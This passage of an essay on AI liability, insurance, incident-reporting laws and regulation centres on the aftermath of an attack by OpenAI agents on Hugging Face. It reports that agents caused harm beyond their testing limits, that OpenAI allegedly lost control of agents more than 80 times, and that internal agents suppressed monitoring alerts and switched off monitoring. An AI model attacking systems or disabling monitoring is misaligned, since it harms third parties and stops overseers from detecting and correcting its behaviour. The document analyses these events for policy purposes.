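OpenAI's internal response was large. The company locked away the prototype, paused a major form of training on the models it was preparing for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to an alarm and who can stop a test. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

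A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed internal safety tests. Dina (2026) mentions the cancellation in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* without linking it to the July attack, but stricter requirements after the attack may well have contributed. No court had ordered any of these steps. On this evidence, a sufficiently alarming near miss can change a developer's conduct faster and more thoroughly than the chatbot lawsuits have.

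The legal response came mostly from state governments. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 4 August a group of 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* inaccurately describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released".

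California sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, alleging that the company endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

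California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, although the court could count many more violations.

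Investors showed no sign of alarm in the first months. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March, and ten weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack, it was in early talks to raise money at about $1.4 trillion. The valuation may have been higher without the attack, but OpenAI has no public share price to check this against. In the same week, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". This suggests he expected shareholders to make caution harder.

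Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that by December OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and the company was struggling to complete a smaller funding round at a reduced valuation. She attributes this to a poorly received model and stronger competitors. If she is right, customers and investors penalised OpenAI for a disappointing product rather than for the break-in.

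### Whether near misses can stand in for disasters

Weil's surcharge would have done nothing here, because the victim didn't sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. He asked OpenAI for the agents' full records, for researchers to study, and for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Companies that depend on each other often have good reasons to stay out of court. In Weil's formula, p therefore has to be the chance that a warning case occurs and somebody sues over it and wins, which may be much lower than the chance of a warning.

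The incident also shows how hard p would be to estimate. Suppose a year of OpenAI's testing carries $100 million of expected uninsurable harm (an invented figure). If all 80 alleged losses of control counted as warnings and led to successful claims, a surcharge of $1.25 million on each would cover it. If only the Hugging Face attack did, the surcharge would have to be $100 million. A court could defend either figure, depending on how it interpreted the other incidents.

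Weil's worry about developers that suppress warnings looks realistic too. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test when it added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. This precaution is worthwhile and takes little effort, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, so someone who steals the model or runs it without those controls would get the more dangerous behaviour. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents, which might also reduce the larger risk. An outsider who saw only that the number of incidents had fallen could not tell which measure was responsible.

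Near misses are still much better evidence than the mere absence of catastrophes, because there are more of them, but the 3/n bound applies to them too. If OpenAI has lost control of its agents 80 times without a catastrophe, the proportion of such incidents that end in one could still be nearly 4%, or about one in 27. The true proportion may be far smaller, since most of the 80 were perhaps trivial, but nobody outside the company can judge without the details that California says it could not get.

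People also can't learn from a near miss unless they detect it. In early October, as California's complaint notes, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents can do that, a fall in recorded incidents could mean that the models have become safer or that the monitoring has stopped working.

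## Insurance, incident reports and rules that act before harm

An insurer can charge a developer for a risk, and a government can require tests, reports or a permit before a release, without waiting for an injury or even a near miss. These measures also have drawbacks, so economists have asked when they work better than letting victims sue.

### Four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the usual starting point. Shavell asks whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. For AI, the answers depend on the type of harm.

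| Test | Chatbot injuries | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | the developer | the developer about its model, governments about weapons and attackers |
| Could the developer pay? | a large one could | not for the worst cases |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | often, because causes are hard to prove | very often, especially if the attacker downloaded the weights |
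| Which system is cheaper? | probably liability | unclear, but few companies need supervision |

For chatbot injuries, the answers mostly favour liability. A regulator writing rules on how a chatbot should talk to a despairing teenager would have to guess at effects that the developer can study in its own conversations. A developer that must pay for injuries can use what it learns to choose safeguards. Families can also help bring harm to light, because a parent with a transcript often learns of it before any official does. But developers may escape lawsuits, and if as few victims collect compensation as in medicine, some simple rules would be useful even for chatbots.

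Catastrophic misuse seems better suited to regulation, because the developer has limited assets and the model is hard to trace. Liability also has less of a cost advantage here. Courts handle no claims until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year, but those inspectors would have only a few companies to inspect. Ball doubts that a central regulator is the best choice, but he similarly says that the law can keep track of frontier developers fairly easily because there are so few of them.

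Shavell concluded that societies broadly follow these tests, leaving everyday accidents to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. If he is right, American policy on frontier AI is an exception, because it still leaves this kind of serious hazard largely to the courts.

### Rules and lawsuits together

A government can use both liability and regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators know too little about each company's risk, and that companies sometimes escape lawsuits or cannot pay damages. Under these assumptions, either liability or regulation could be the better of the two, but using both is generally better than using either alone.

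Suppose two developers have AI models, one ordinary and one dangerous, and a regulator cannot tell which is which. Each developer knows which it has and expects to pay for a fifth of any harm.

| Tests before release | Cost of tests | Expected harm, ordinary model | Expected harm, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $25 million |
| Basic | $1 million | $1 million | $15 million |
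| Full | $3 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |

With liability alone, the developer of the dangerous model runs the full tests and the developer of the ordinary model runs none. Tests and harm together cost society $10 million. If there is only a regulator, its best option is to require full tests of both models. This lowers the total to $8.5 million but wastes money on the ordinary model. If the regulator requires only basic tests and victims can still sue, the ordinary model gets basic tests, the dangerous one gets full tests, and the total falls to $7 million.

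The rule can be fairly lenient here because the threat of lawsuits makes the developer of the dangerous model do more than the rule requires. The threat doesn't have this effect if the developer does not know its model is dangerous, or if the harm would far exceed its assets. So where a catastrophe is possible, the rule itself has to be strict enough.

### How a premium brings the cost forward

Liability insurance replaces an uncertain payment years from now with a premium due this year. In an earlier example, one victim in five collected compensation, after six years. The company skipped a safeguard that cost $0.8 million because that delay cut its expected saving from $1 million to $0.43 million.

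Suppose the company buys insurance against those claims, and the insurer earns 3% a year on the premium until it has to pay. The insurer can then charge a company with the safeguard about $0.84 million less, which makes the safeguard barely worth buying. Insurance removes most of the effect of delay, but the discount still doesn't reflect the losses of the four in five victims who never collect. If every victim collected, the discount would be about $4.2 million.

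The discount depends on whether the insurer can see the safeguard. Shavell shows that if insurers can observe how careful a company is, they will charge it for the harm it can be expected to cause, and the company will choose the best level of care. If they cannot, a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one. Economists call the resulting loss of incentive to take care moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by leaving the company to bear part of each loss, which preserves some of that incentive.

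### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer and sometimes only helped them avoid blame. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects examples of both. Car insurers tested how well cars withstood crashes long before the federal regulator did, and later lobbied for mandatory airbags. In an American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But some cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damning information, and insurers have coached employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on avoiding discrimination.

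The bad examples all arise because an insurer pays for legal liability rather than for the harm itself, so it gains as much from a good legal defence as from a good safeguard. If a developer is already tempted not to look for faults, such an insurer would strengthen that temptation. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about and makes safety a better investment than legal defence.

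He expects insurance to do more to prevent catastrophes than to prevent small, frequent accidents, even though insurers have the most data on the frequent ones. An insurer can cover small accidents first and learn from the claims, but if it could lose billions of dollars at once, it has to study the danger in advance. The pollution research he cites fits this. Insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make companies more careful, while insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make them less careful.

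The insurers with the best safety records are mostly mutuals, which their customers own, and specialists in one industry. Competition can discourage an insurer from investing in safety, because rivals can then offer lower prices to the customers it has made safer. Almost all insurers fail with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, because they cannot adjust premiums in response to claims that nobody has made yet.

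### Exclusions and specialist policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses that AI caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered optional wording to exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that insurers fear many identical claims at once. For instance, a misconfigured AI inspection system on a factory line can pass thousands of defective units before anyone notices.

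By August, a lawyer was seeing more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the new wording (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). But most policies still did not mention AI in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Insurers were acting before many claims had come in. In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

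An insurer's refusal to provide coverage is an early safety signal, since it can come before any injury. But a general exclusion is a noisy signal, because it treats a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

Specialist policies could better distinguish careful customers from careless ones. The start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Harbor's approach comes close to the favourable case in the theory, because the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In November Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). CFC, following another insurer, Beazley,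 added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026).

Policies like Harbor's and Cowbell's are for deployers, so they would affect a frontier developer only indirectly, for example if insurers charged deployers less for using a safer model. Insurance for catastrophes hardly exists. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic also expressed doubts about insurers' capacity in its prospectus.

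### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power began with the same insurance gap. Electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, directed liability for accidents to them and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming a joint pool, American Nuclear Insurers.

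The nuclear insurance pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its surcharges agree reasonably well with the federal nuclear regulator's findings. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers later found that the insurers' figure was closer to the actual accident record.

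Insurers were much less successful with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with little data, but not one they have overlooked. He adds that governments did not foresee the attacks either.

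He proposes a similar law for AI, which would require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use an insurance company they own, because it would not challenge its owner's optimism. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of such cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers did not. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits and many exclusions would achieve little.

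The proposal would at least give somebody outside the developer a financial reason to study these risks, but the premium may be too small to influence the developer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for smaller policies. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover until a developer adopted certain safeguards, since the developer could not legally operate without cover. But that is close to licensing, and the insurer would need most of the expertise a regulator would need.

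The limit also excludes most of the loss from the worst disasters. A $2 billion policy covers 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, so its price would reflect little of how far losses might exceed $2 billion. The nuclear pool has always operated alongside a federal agency that licenses and inspects every American reactor, so it is a better precedent for adding insurance to regulation than for replacing regulation with insurance.

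### Duties to report incidents

Insurers and regulators both need to know what has gone wrong. Several laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities within days, whether or not a victim sues.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
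| New York's RAISE Act | similar incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | serious incidents, including deaths | without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as recruitment software | serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | originally August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay most rules for these systems until December 2027 |

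These deadlines are much shorter than the months or years that lawsuits take, but they start only when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, well within even New York's limit, but the harmful delay came before that discovery. A chatbot developer may first learn of a user's suicide when the family sues, in which case the incident report comes after the lawsuit.

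SB 53's narrow coverage is a bigger problem. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. A single suicide after conversations with a chatbot would almost certainly not qualify, though it could count as a serious incident under the EU's definition, which includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly.

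No report under these laws is publicly known to have changed an AI product. This is only weak evidence that the laws are failing, because California keeps the reports confidential and is due to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The closest thing to a visible result is California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which cites what OpenAI allegedly told state officials about losing control of its agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI disclosed this because SB 53 required it to.

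The record is better for self-driving cars. The federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes since 2021. In May 2024 it opened an investigation of Waymo after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations, and a year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars that had been prone to hitting gates and chains. But the regulator could count similar crashes, question the company and press for a recall, whereas California's emergency services office, which receives the SB 53 reports, cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

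### New rules on who pays

Legislatures can also strengthen or weaken the signal by changing liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe the question that OpenAI and the families are still arguing about in San Francisco. Victims do not have to prove negligence, and they can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

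The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. In the care model, this should raise q, the chance that a victim collects. A company can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defense covers the surprises that worry people most about new models. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside any business.

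In the United States, some bills would expand AI developers' liability and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims and state attorneys general sue. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over the use of AI by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published certain information about their models. Other proposals would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, but in March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override many of them, and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's crimes.

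None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, wrote in November that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI but might do so after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Bills that this Congress does not pass expire in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, developers have to guess which rules will apply to harms from their current models, and those that expect Congress to protect them have less reason to be careful now.

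### Asking a court to act first

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a court to impose limits on AI developers that Congress had not. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Swenson, the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

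The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The complaint uses the companies' warnings about catastrophe as evidence, which may lead other executives to say less about such risks. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

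The groups can sue before a catastrophe happens. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Winning is likely to be much harder. The judge would have to find that developing a more capable model is unlawful or unfair, even though no statute says it is, and would need evidence that grave harm is likely, not just possible.

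Shavell's tests also suggest that a court is badly placed to make this decision. An order to stop works even when a company could not pay for the harm or would escape a lawsuit over it, because the order does not depend on damages. But it requires more technical knowledge than an ordinary injury case, and a judge has no staff of AI researchers. The judge would have to decide which models count as new, which tests would make one acceptable and when to lift the order. The order would also bind only five companies, not their competitors. A narrower request, such as stopping one model after it failed a particular test, would suit a court better.

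This route can also be slow. Garcia waited seven months for a ruling on whether her claims could proceed. At its pace of one model every seven or eight weeks, OpenAI could release four more in that time. Plaintiffs can ask for an emergency order, but they would then have to persuade a judge of an unusually broad danger with very little evidence.

### Private governance

Ball would rather have private certifiers make these decisions than judges or a single government regulator. The certifiers would check that developers who opt in meet a higher standard of care than the law requires. They would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

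Ball's main argument is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Some laws apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. He points out that reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training, fell below many of these thresholds although they were plainly at the frontier. He would supervise the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack, which mainly involved an unreleased prototype, supports including internal models. A certifier could also help developers share safety information, which they might otherwise avoid doing for fear of breaking competition law.

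Competition between certifiers is also the plan's main danger. Developers have a reason to choose lenient certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient to attract customers. Ball includes safeguards under government supervision, but the government would need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier. Protecting certified developers from lawsuits is easiest to defend for uses that benefit other people so much that fear of lawsuits would keep too many of those uses off the market.

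### The costs of acting early

Any authority that acts before harm occurs has to rely on an estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety review delays each release by two months, costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, and halves the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The review is well worth having if that risk is 1 in 1,000 per release, because it prevents $500 million of expected harm, but it does more harm than good if the risk is 1 in 10,000, because it then prevents only $50 million. A record without disasters would not settle which figure is right. A regulator that blocks a good model also gets little feedback, because the people it would have helped do not know what they missed.

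Governments can be as slow as courts. The European Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and more than four years passed before it applied. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 18 months before it takes effect. A rule can work faster than a lawsuit once it is in force, but someone has to write it before the danger arrives.

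Early rules can also favour large companies. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year is a minor expense for a developer with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. Compulsory insurance could have the same effect, and Trout warns that if the largest developers could insure themselves, smaller ones might find no insurer and have to stop. SB 53 reduces the burden on smaller companies by applying most of its duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

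Such exemptions protect competition, but they rest on the assumption that small companies will not soon have dangerous models. Ball expects any capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year of first appearing. A law that covers only the largest developers may therefore give the public little more than a year's warning before companies it exempts can afford the same capability.
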